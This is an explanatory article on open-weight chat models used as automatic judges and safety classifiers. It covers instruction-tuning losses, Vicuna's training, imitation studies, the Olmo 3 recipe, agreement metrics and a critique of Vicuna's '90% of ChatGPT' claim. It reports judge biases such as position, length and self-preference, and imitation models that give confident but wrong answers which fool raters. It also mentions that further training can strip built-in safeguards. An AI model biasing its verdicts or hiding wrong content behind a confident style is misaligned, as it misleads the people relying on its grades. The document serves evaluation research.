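# Open instruction-tuned chat models as automatic evaluators and classifiers

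## How a chat model is made and how it can grade or label text

An open chat model is a language model that follows instructions in conversation and has weights (the numbers it learned in training) that anyone can download and run. Most people know these models as assistants, but researchers and companies also use them to score or label text from other sources. For example, a model might give another model's answer a mark out of ten, or label a text "harmful" or "safe". A language model that scores or compares answers is called a judge. A guard model is trained to label prompts or replies as safe or unsafe under a written policy.

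Chat models are attractive as graders mainly because they cost less than human raters. An open-ended request ("write a travel post about Hawaii") has no single right answer that a program could check, and older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, are little help. People can rate such answers, but this is slow and expensive. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, therefore proposed using strong chat models in place of human raters, and also tested Vicuna, an early open chat model, as a judge. Because the models are meant to replace human raters, human labels, meaning judgments made by people, remain the standard for everything below.

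### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)), with the sum over every token u in the vocabulary.

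*Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* (2023) describes text generation as a loop in which the model splits the input into tokens, computes a probability distribution over possible next tokens, outputs the most probable one, appends it to the input and computes the distribution again. Many systems instead draw a token at random from the distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. A model used as a judge generates its verdict the same way it generates any other text.

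Developers first train the model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. At each position, the penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total loss.

Pretraining produces a base model, which completes text. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) describes a basic mismatch between that objective and the goal of following instructions. Given "What is the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with more quiz questions, because a lot of text on the web lists questions one after another.

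### Instruction tuning and the masked loss

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and good replies, so that the model answers as an assistant. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) used examples from older language-processing datasets recast as instructions, requests and replies that people wrote from scratch, text that proprietary models generated, and conversations that users had shared. Many chat models later go through reinforcement learning from human preferences as well, but supervised training on examples is what turns a model that completes text into one that answers requests.

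Each conversation becomes one long sequence of tokens. Special markers show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin, and another marker closes each reply. The loss looks like the one for the base model with a single change, a switch m that is 1 for tokens in the assistant's replies and 0 for all the others:

L = − Σⱼ mⱼ · log p(tⱼ | t₁, …, tⱼ₋₁)

Here tⱼ is the token at position j, and p is the probability that the model gives it after reading all the earlier tokens. Suppose a user's request has twelve tokens and the reply has three, and the model gives the reply tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The request tokens contribute nothing, and the reply tokens contribute 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or 1.02. Many implementations divide this sum by the number of reply tokens, which gives 0.34.

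The masked tokens are left out of the penalty but stay in the input, and the model conditions every word of the reply on them. The penalty does include the marker that ends the reply, which is how the model learns to stop. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking: the model should learn to produce replies, and training it to predict users' questions wastes effort and can lead it to memorise them.

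Standard instruction tuning gives prompt tokens a weight of 0 in the training loss and reply tokens a weight of 1. These weights are more a convention than a proven optimum. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that prompts carry cues about the task that a model could usefully learn from, and they make both weights adjustable.

The same training method can produce a trained judge, which is a specialist grader rather than a general chat model prompted to grade. In each training example, the user's turn contains the question, the answers and the grading criteria, and the assistant's turn contains the verdict. The loss is computed only on the verdict.

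### Why researchers choose open weights

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight if its developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain its full probability distribution. A closed model is a service that takes in text and returns text, with the processing hidden from the user.

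The most obvious advantage of using a downloaded model as a judge is that its weights don't change. Scores from March and September are comparable only if the same judge gave both. Vendors update commercial models, sometimes without announcing it, and also withdraw them. Claude Sonnet 3.5, for example, came out in June 2024, and studies that used it as a measuring instrument lost access to it when its maker retired it in October 2025 (dates from Wolfrath, Conroy et al., 2026, *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*).

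A user can also run an open-weight model on local machines, so that patient records or private messages never leave those machines. Running the model alone avoids the hidden system prompts and filters that surround a commercial one. Michaelov and colleagues stress this point because nobody outside the company can tell whether a closed product's answer came from the language model or from something added to it.

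Users can also train an open model further, including with changes to its architecture. They can see the probability of every token, whereas commercial services restrict this access. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that ChatGPT exposed only the five most probable tokens at each position and that Gemini, at the time, exposed none. Researchers can instead ask a closed model to write its probabilities down, as Chen, Liu and colleagues did in *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of decision tasks. Michaelov and colleagues object to this in principle, because nothing guarantees that the number a model writes matches the probability it assigns.

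Open-weights releases leave out the training code and the training dataset, according to the Open Source Initiative. Its stricter standard, version 1.0 of its definition of open source AI, requires the complete code for training and running the system, including any code that filtered the data. Without the training data, a user cannot rule out that a model used as a judge was trained on the test questions whose answers it now grades.

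The advantages above do not guarantee that a model is a good judge, and downloading it does not ensure identical results everywhere. Hardware, software versions and quantisation (storing the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory) can all change a model's output. The developer may also replace the files or take them down, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record the source and date of the download and keep a copy if they can. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that running open models requires graphics processors that many academic groups lack, and more technical work than using a commercial interface. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns that developers cannot recall released weights and that users can bypass built-in safeguards through further training.

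### Three ways to grade an answer

Zheng and colleagues distinguish three formats for judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Their prompt asks for a short explanation first and then a verdict in a fixed form, so that a program can find it. In single-answer grading, the judge receives one answer and gives it a score, which in their case runs from 1 to 10. Reference-guided grading adds a correct or exemplary answer to the prompt and can be combined with either of the other two formats.

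The choice between pairwise comparisons and single scores depends partly on how many judgments each requires. Comparing n models with one another takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, which is 15 for six models and 435 for thirty. Single scoring needs only one judgment per answer, and the scores can be converted into comparisons by treating the higher-scoring answer as the better one. But single scores can miss small differences, since two answers of slightly different quality may both get an 8. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

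A reference answer matters most for questions with a right or wrong answer. A judge model that cannot solve a maths problem has little basis for marking it, and even one that can solve it may repeat a mistake from a wrong answer in the prompt. If nobody has written a reference, Zheng and colleagues have the judge model solve the problem in a separate call, without the candidate answers, and then insert that solution into the grading prompt as the reference. Questions of style or helpfulness may have no such answer, so the judge uses a rubric instead, which is a set of written criteria, often with a description of what each score means.

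*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative judges, which produce a judgment as text, from discriminative judges, which developers train to map a question and an answer directly to a number. It also distinguishes judgment errors from judgment biases. An error happens when the judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to estimate an answer's quality. A bias is a systematic shift in the verdict caused by something irrelevant to the task, when the answer's quality stays the same. Causes include the answer's place in the prompt (position bias), its length (verbosity bias), and whether the judge itself or a related model wrote it (self-preference). The distinction matters when fixing a judge, because a reference answer may correct an error without removing a bias.

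### Labels from token probabilities

Classification asks for a category instead of a grade. Google's *ShieldGemma model card* documents a typical prompt for a family of open-weight guard models. It casts the model as a policy expert, gives the text to check and the rule that applies, and asks whether the text breaks the rule. The answer must begin with "Yes" or "No". The user then has no need to let the model write anything. One pass through the model yields the probabilities of both words as the next token, and from them a score:

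score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) writes the same quantity in terms of logits. The softmax denominator cancels, leaving the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(Yes) − z(No)))). Here the difference is about 1.10, which again gives 0.75.

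A score is more useful than a one-word answer because the user can choose the threshold. A children's site might block everything above 0.3, while a research archive might block only what scores above 0.9. *Using Foundation Models to Detect Policy Violations with Minimal Supervision* suggests sending only uncertain cases, with scores near 0.5, to human raters. When there are more than two categories, Chen and colleagues give each one a short label such as A, B or C and normalise over the labels in the same way.

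Several details can make this number misleading. "Yes" and "yes" may be different tokens, so *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) recommends adding up the probabilities of all spellings of a label. A model may also favour the letter A whatever it stands for, so *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* assigns letters to meanings at random for each question. A harder problem is that a chat model may begin with "Sure" or a refusal. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.03 and "No" 0.01, the formula still returns 0.75, although the model would begin with something else 96% of the time. *My Answer is C* (2024) warns against treating first-token probabilities as a stand-in for the answer a chat model writes out. For a model that must reason before it answers, Chen and colleagues read the probabilities at the start of the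 final answer.

The alternative is to add a classification layer. Before a language model computes its logits, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state. *Leveraging Conditional Mutual Information to Improve Large Language Model Fine-Tuning For Classification* (2025) gives the standard form, in which the layer multiplies the last token's hidden state h by a new matrix W with one column per category, then applies softmax.

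P(category | text) = softmax(hW)

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and two categories, W has 8,192 entries. These start out meaningless, so developers must train them on labelled examples, usually together with the rest of the model. *Speech-Based Cognitive Screening* (2025) used a three-layer version and applied it only to open-weight models, because closed models do not expose their hidden states.

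Comparing the logits for "Yes" and "No" is similar to adding a classification layer, since both methods compute weighted sums of the model's final hidden state. The token method uses weights the language model already has and takes its rule from the prompt. Someone who wants a different rule can rewrite a sentence of the prompt and run the model again, though the model may not apply the new rule well. An added layer has its categories fixed by its training examples and cannot write an explanation. However, it assigns all its probability to those categories, while the token method can assign some to other tokens, such as "Sure".

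### Measuring a judge against people

Agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It depends heavily on how ties are treated. Suppose a judge and a human each compare 100 pairs of answers. On 50 pairs, both pick a winner, and they pick the same one 45 times. On the other 50, at least one of them declares a tie, and they match 15 times. Agreement is 90% if pairs with ties are excluded and 60% if they are included. Random guessing among the available verdicts would reach 50% without ties and 33% with them. People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with humans is best compared with the agreement between two humans on the same items.

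Lopsided labels cause a different trouble. Suppose two raters each call 90% of items safe and hand out their labels independently. Both choose "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both choose "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two raters actually agree on 90% of items, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or only 0.44. Out of 100 items, we would expect them to agree on 82 by chance, so their 90 agreements include only 8 of the 18 possible beyond chance.

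| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 85 | 5 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 5 | 5 |

Each rater labeled ten items unsafe, but only five items got that label from both. If both raters had called half the items safe, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80.

For a guard model, the rare category is usually the one that matters, and precision and recall measure how well the model handles it. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that the model flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard model flags 120 messages, including 80 of the harmful ones. Its precision is 80/120, or 67%, and its recall is 80/100, or 80%. Researchers often combine the two in their harmonic mean, the F1 score, which is 0.73 here. Lowering the threshold on the Yes/No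 score raises recall or leaves it unchanged, and usually lowers precision.

Precision also depends on how common harm is. Suppose the same guard model checks 1,000 messages, of which only 10 are harmful. If it still catches 80% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 4.4% of the safe ones, it flags 52 messages, of which 8 are harmful. Its precision falls to 15%, although the model hasn't changed. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data on which people test a classifier and the data on which they use it.

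Swap consistency measures how often a pairwise judge gives the same verdict when the order of the two answers is reversed. The user runs each comparison twice, once in each order, and counts the verdict as the same if the same answer wins both times or both runs end in a tie. If 35 of 50 pairs get the same verdict, consistency is 70%. If whichever answer came first won both runs in 12 of the other 15 pairs, the judge has a position bias towards the first answer. As a cautious remedy, Zheng and colleagues suggest counting a win only when an answer wins in both orders and recording a tie otherwise.

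High consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. A judge that always picked the longer of two answers would score 100% for consistency on pairs of unequal length, and only a comparison with human labels would reveal the flaw.

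## Vicuna: a chat model trained on shared ChatGPT conversations

Vicuna-13B is an open-weight chat model with about 13 billion weights. The Vicuna Team (2023), students and advisers from UC Berkeley, Stanford and three other universities, released it on 30 March 2023 and claimed, based on GPT-4's grades, that it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. They took a base model from Meta and trained it further to write ChatGPT's side of conversations that people had posted online. Several other open models of that spring were built in much the same way. How much such a model learns from its teacher matters for grading, because a judge has to recognise wrong answers, and sounding like ChatGPT doesn't help it do that.

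### From web pages to a chat model

The base model was LLaMA-13B, which Meta had trained on about a trillion tokens of public text in 135,000 GPU hours. The conversations came from ShareGPT, a website where users could publish their exchanges with ChatGPT. The first release used about 70,000 of them. By the time Zheng and colleagues wrote their paper on language models as judges, the collection had grown to 125,000 after cleaning, and most published details are about this larger version.

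The developers converted the conversations from HTML back to markdown, a plain-text notation for headings, lists and code. They then removed some inappropriate or low-quality samples and cut long conversations into segments of at most 2,048 tokens, the longest input they trained the model to handle. This produced 257,000 training sequences with an average of 2.9 turns each. Cutting can separate a reply from the earlier text it responds to, so the model trains on the reply without that context.

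The developers used the usual masked loss, computed over every chatbot reply in a segment. Each weight update used a batch of 128 sequences and a learning rate (which sets the size of the adjustment) of 0.00002. They went through the data three times, or about 6,000 updates. The dataset contains 370 million tokens, about 1/2,700 of the number LLaMA was pretrained on.

Training the first release took one day on eight A100 graphics processors, and the longest of the later runs took about two. The Vicuna Team put the cost at around $300 for the model with 13 billion weights and $140 for the one with 7 billion. They saved money by renting spot instances, discounted cloud machines that the provider can take back without waiting for the job to finish, and using software that resumed interrupted work elsewhere. The larger model would have cost about $1,000 at ordinary prices. These figures exclude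 the cost of producing the base model and the conversations, which ChatGPT's users had already produced for free.

### Alpaca and the effect of the data

Vicuna's training code built on that of Alpaca, a Stanford model that also started from LLaMA. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated both the requests and the replies in Alpaca's 52,000 examples, at a cost of about $500. Alpaca's developers used self-instruct, a method in which a language model is given a few sample tasks and generates more of the same kind, along with the replies. Each example has one request and one reply, and the replies average 65 tokens. Replies in Vicuna's full set average 373 tokens, and the requests are for things that people actually wanted from a chatbot.

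Zheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna on three versions of the data to see which features of the data mattered. "All" is the full set, and "Single" keeps only the first turn of each conversation. For "Selected", they took conversations with at least three turns by GPT-4, sorted them into 3,000 clusters and kept the most central conversation from each. They tested the resulting models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups that GPT-4 grades out of 10.

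| Training data | Tokens | Sequences | Turns per sequence | Tokens per reply | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaMA-7B) | – | – | – | – | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| Alpaca | 4.4M | 52,000 | 1.0 | 65 | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Selected | 4.8M | 3,000 | 4.0 | 343 | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Single | 184M | 257,000 | 1.0 | 473 | 44.1 | 6.04 |
| All | 370M | 257,000 | 2.9 | 373 | 47.1 | 6.00 |

GPT-4 graded the model trained on the 3,000 selected sequences nearly as high as the one trained on the full set, which has about 77 times as many tokens. Training on the selected sequences barely raised the exam score, which rose with the amount of data. Training on Alpaca's data, which has almost as many tokens as the selected set, led to a slightly higher exam score and a much lower MT-Bench score. Leaving out the later turns of each conversation made no visible difference on MT-Bench, which is odd because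 half of its questions are follow-ups.

The comparison is confounded because the selected set differs from the others in quality and conversation length as well as size, and the model went through it five times instead of three. But the two tests clearly measure different things. With the full data, the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 47.0 to 52.1 on MMLU and from 2.61 to 6.39 on MT-Bench. GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 70.0 and 7.94. Vicuna had closed about 70% of the gap to GPT-3.5 on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades, and a little over a fifth of the gap on MMLU.

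### What copying transfers

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) investigated this discrepancy in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and two sizes of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, varying the amount of training data from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. Their narrow dataset contained 6,000 short factual questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia.

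Seventy-one crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. These ratings soon stopped improving with more data but kept improving with a larger base model.

The results on the factual test, Natural Questions, were very different. Training on the broad data lowered LLaMA-13B's score from 20 to 15 and the 7-billion-weight model's from 17 to 10. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the narrow dataset instead raised the two models' scores to 27 and 22, respectively, so copying one specific skill worked quite well.

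Training on the broad data did teach the imitation models ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the base model also gave a list 13% of the time, and the imitation model with the most training data did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, an imitation model gave an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong throughout. The imitation models also produced less toxic text as training went on, because they learned ChatGPT's caution and declined in a similar way.

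Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expertise or much time are easily fooled by confident, well-organised answers. GPT-4 showed the same trends when given the same comparisons. This is a concern for replacing human raters with a model, because the two can agree and both miss the errors.

Their explanation is that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining, and that a modest amount of further training mostly teaches it to express that knowledge. Imitation may even do harm, because when ChatGPT's reply states a fact the smaller model never learned, the loss still rewards the smaller model for producing it, which teaches it to state things it has no basis for.

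This account has some weak points. Gudibande and colleagues saw no gain on any benchmark they measured, including MMLU, whereas Zheng and colleagues saw MMLU rise steadily with more ShareGPT data. Gudibande and colleagues used less data, went through it once instead of three times, and report a learning rate a hundred times higher. Nobody has isolated which of these differences mattered. Part of the drop on Natural Questions may also come from the scoring, which requires an exact match and so can penalise a chatty answer that contains the right fact. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only supervised training on simply collected data, and that ChatGPT may have seen some of the test questions in its own training.

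### A thousand careful examples

Evidence from the same month was more hopeful for small-scale training. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion weights, on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens in total. They took 750 examples from community websites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The requests were varied, and the replies were all written in the style of a helpful assistant.

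Crowd workers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They judged its answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as those of Google's Bard in 58%. LIMA also did better than a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca trained on 52 times as many examples. In tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the grader, filtering the data for quality raised the score by half a point on a six-point scale, while using up to sixteen times as much data of the same kind did not improve it. LIMA's original 1,000 training examples contained no dialogue, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues to the training data, it failed on 1 of 46.

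From this they argue for the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the hypothesis that almost all of a model's knowledge and abilities come from pretraining and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. Gudibande and colleagues agree, but they think the change of manner hides a lack of ability, while Zhou and colleagues think it is most of what a strong base model still needs.

LIMA does not refute the imitation study, because its main evidence is human preference, which had failed to expose the imitations' errors. Its base model was also five times as large as the largest one in the imitation study, and Gudibande and colleagues had recommended using better base models. Zhou and colleagues add that good examples take much effort to write, and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can still produce a poor answer. With only 13 examples of refusal in its training data,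 LIMA answered 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely, but only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent.

### How developers build an open chat model now

Both studies date from 2023, when open developers had modest base models and usually did a single round of supervised training. A common approach today comes from Tülu 3, a recipe the Allen Institute for AI published in 2024. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which still follows it, describes three phases: supervised tuning on requests and replies, training on pairs of better and worse replies, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The institute applied these practices to its own models in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For the next generation, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints along with the final weights, so outsiders can follow each step.

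**Supervised tuning** still relies on imitation, but on a much larger scale. The 32-billion-weight model first learned from about 2.25 million examples in which written-out reasoning comes before the answer. Much of this reasoning came from two open-weight models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, starts from that reasoning model and was trained further on about 2.15 million examples of direct replies, many of them by GPT-4.1. In a test with the 7-billion-weight version, starting from the reasoning model raised the average over ten benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 without making the answers noticeably longer. Ettinger and colleagues also ran generated code against test cases, checked whether replies obeyed instructions that can be checked by counting, and discarded the failures. Vicuna's developers describe no such check on whether ChatGPT's answers were right.

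**Preference training** uses a method called direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each example has a request, a preferred reply c and a rejected reply r. In its standard form the loss is

L = −log σ(β · [log(p(c)/p₀(c)) − log(p(r)/p₀(r))])

where p is the probability that the current model gives to a whole reply, p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before this phase, σ is the sigmoid function, and β is a constant that controls how far the model may drift from the copy. At the start the two models are identical, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training raises the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowers that of the rejected one by 3. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.47.

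Ettinger and colleagues made many of the pairs without a rater, taking the preferred reply from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a model in the same family with only 0.6 billion weights. One experiment with these pairs bears on the imitation debate. An early version of their 7-billion-weight reasoning model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Further supervised training on the large model's replies lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO, using the same replies as the better half of each pair, raised it to 72.9. The model could still learn from the contrast between good and bad replies after copying the good ones had stopped helping.

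The developers obtained other pairs by having GPT-4.1 grade the replies of several models. At first these pairs brought no improvement over the older data, probably because all the replies were good and the pairs had little contrast. The pairs became useful once the developers included weak models among the candidates and used the worst reply as the rejected one. The judge also tended to favour longer replies, and a model trained on its choices would have learned to ramble. For ordinary chat, the developers therefore kept only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 100 tokens.

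**Reinforcement learning** has the model write several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes the better ones more likely. The amount of credit for answer i is its advantage,

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

where r stands for the scores within the group. If two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25. Each correct answer then gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the system drops the prompt because there is nothing to learn from it.

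A program checks maths answers against a reference, runs tests on code, and checks each condition in instructions such as a word limit. Ordinary conversation can't be checked this way, so Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3 32B, an open-weight chat model, score those replies between 0 and 1. General chat makes up about 29% of the prompts in this phase, so an open judge already has considerable influence on how a new open chat model turns out.

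The scores of the 32-billion-weight chat model after each phase show where the gains came from.

| Benchmark | Supervised tuning | + preference training | + reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFBench (checkable instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
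| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, graded by a model) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Factual recall barely changed, as the 2023 studies would suggest. The jump in maths is harder to reconcile with the idea that later training only teaches a format, although Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on a good deal of worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning lowered the model's chat benchmark score by ten points.

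All this costs far more than Vicuna did. The 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days to train on 1,024 H100 graphics processors, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. The three phases after pretraining took about nine of those days.

Newer recipes keep the same general outline but change some of the steps. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained in the same three phases and provides a checkpoint from each. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO, with feedback from an open reward model, a judge that scores a reply directly as a number. The feedback therefore applies to the model's own replies rather than to a fixed set of pairs. The developers collected no new human labels.

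### Licences and consent

People posted conversations on ShareGPT to show them to others, and neither account of Vicuna's training mentions asking their permission to train a model on them. The Vicuna Team limited its online demo to non-commercial use, citing LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms for the text its models generate and ShareGPT's privacy practices, and invited anyone who saw a violation to get in touch. It published the weights and code but decided not to release the dataset. This spared ShareGPT users further exposure but prevented outsiders from checking the training data.

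Zheng and colleagues handled consent differently on Chatbot Arena, their website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed the release of their conversations, and the researchers planned to remove personal information before publishing any. Gudibande and colleagues asked whether open developers should go on "stealing" (their quotation marks) what OpenAI and other companies had built.

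Later projects have partly resolved this. Ettinger and colleagues removed examples with non-commercial or unclear licences, as well as replies that mention other model developers. Vicuna could not always identify itself accurately, probably because it was trained on ChatGPT's replies. Their filtered data still contains a lot of text generated by GPT-4.1, so the question of what a company may forbid others to do with its model's output remains. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) documents its data more fully, with a public list of all the training datasets, their versions and their licences.

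## The claim that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality

In a footnote to the 90% figure in Vicuna's announcement, the Vicuna Team called its test "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4" and said that more rigorous work was needed. The arithmetic behind the figure is easy to check, and the same problems arise whenever someone divides one model's score by another's.

### How GPT-4 arrived at the number

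GPT-4 both wrote the test questions and graded the answers. Vicuna's developers prompted it for questions that would challenge weaker models, in eight categories including roleplay, coding and maths, and Fermi problems (rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up). They selected ten questions per category and collected answers from LLaMA, Alpaca, ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Vicuna. Each grading prompt contained one question, Vicuna's answer and one opponent's answer. GPT-4 gave each answer a mark out of 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and the developers added up each model's marks across the 80 questions.

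| Opponent | Opponent's total | Vicuna's total | Vicuna's total ÷ opponent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 135% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 121% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

The 90% claim is based on the last two rows, where Vicuna's total is more than 90% of its opponent's. But Vicuna's total changes from row to row. The developers describe collecting only one set of answers from Vicuna, and GPT-4 gave that set 704 points when comparing it with Alpaca's answers and 638 when comparing it with ChatGPT's. This 66-point difference is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. Vicuna's 704 points against Alpaca are also more than the 693 ChatGPT got against Vicuna.

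GPT-4 seems to have scored each answer partly by comparison with the other answer in the pair, so an answer scored higher when paired with a weak one. Chance may account for some of the difference, since a model that samples its output can give the same answer different scores each time. Either way, Vicuna's score of 638 comes from being paired with ChatGPT and can't be read as a fixed measure of quality.

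### What a ratio of scores can mean

Other results from the same test give good reason to distrust the ratio. Alpaca's total score was 83% of Vicuna's and LLaMA's was 74%, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer to theirs on more than 90% of the questions. A model can therefore score 83% of another model's total and still lose to it on nearly every question. Vicuna did much better against ChatGPT than those two models did against Vicuna. GPT-4 rated its answer equal to or better than ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions.

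Ratios make sense for quantities with a true zero, such as weight or money. Nobody has established which mark out of ten corresponds to an answer with no quality at all, so the percentage depends on where zero is placed. Counted from a mark of 0, Vicuna's total of 638 is 92% of ChatGPT's 693. If GPT-4 in practice gives a useless answer a 5, eighty useless answers would total 400, and Vicuna would have 238 points above that floor to ChatGPT's 293, or 81%. If the floor is instead 513, the total for LLaMA, a model with no chat training, Vicuna has 125 points to ChatGPT's 180, or 69%.

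A total score also doesn't show which kinds of question the points came from. On the later MT-Bench questions, Zheng and colleagues report each model's win rate against all the others, by category. In the humanities, Vicuna won 47.5% of its comparisons and GPT-3.5 won 53.8%, but in maths the figures were 18.0% and 63.8%. Vicuna's percentage of ChatGPT's score would have been lower on a test with more maths and higher on one made up of essay questions. The Vicuna Team had also noticed that GPT-4 was "not very good at judging coding/math tasks", so its marks were least reliable in areas where Vicuna was weak.

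The 92% figure supports only a fairly modest claim. GPT-4 wrote the questions, saw both models' answers, and gave ChatGPT's an average score of 8.7 and Vicuna's 8.0. That is a real achievement for a $300 training run, but it is compatible with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that imitation models pick up ChatGPT's style much faster than its knowledge.

The order of the answers may also have affected the score. The Vicuna Team describes a single prompt per question and does not say which model's answer came first or mention a second run with the answers swapped. Position bias can be large enough to decide a comparison like this one. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that, with ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna could be made to beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions by choosing the order. GPT-4 is a steadier judge than ChatGPT, but without a swap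 there is no way to tell whether position raised or lowered the 92%.

### MT-Bench and the human check

Vicuna's developers set out to test the method properly a few months later. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-turn questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. In one, the model must write a travel post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A, which requires it to use its earlier answer as well as follow the new instruction.

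A model's MT-Bench score is the average of 160 marks out of 10, one for each turn. GPT-4 gives each mark without seeing a rival's answer, so that answer can't influence it. Vicuna-13B's 6.39 is 80% of GPT-3.5's 7.94, twelve percentage points below the figure from March. The questions, the grading format and the version of Vicuna had all changed, so the drop has no single cause, but it shows how much the percentage depends on things other than the model.

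The more important step was to compare GPT-4's verdicts with people's. Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 raters, mostly graduate students, who cast about 3,000 votes. Each rater compared pairs of answers to at least 20 questions, and the answers came from six models, from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 judged the same pairs in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

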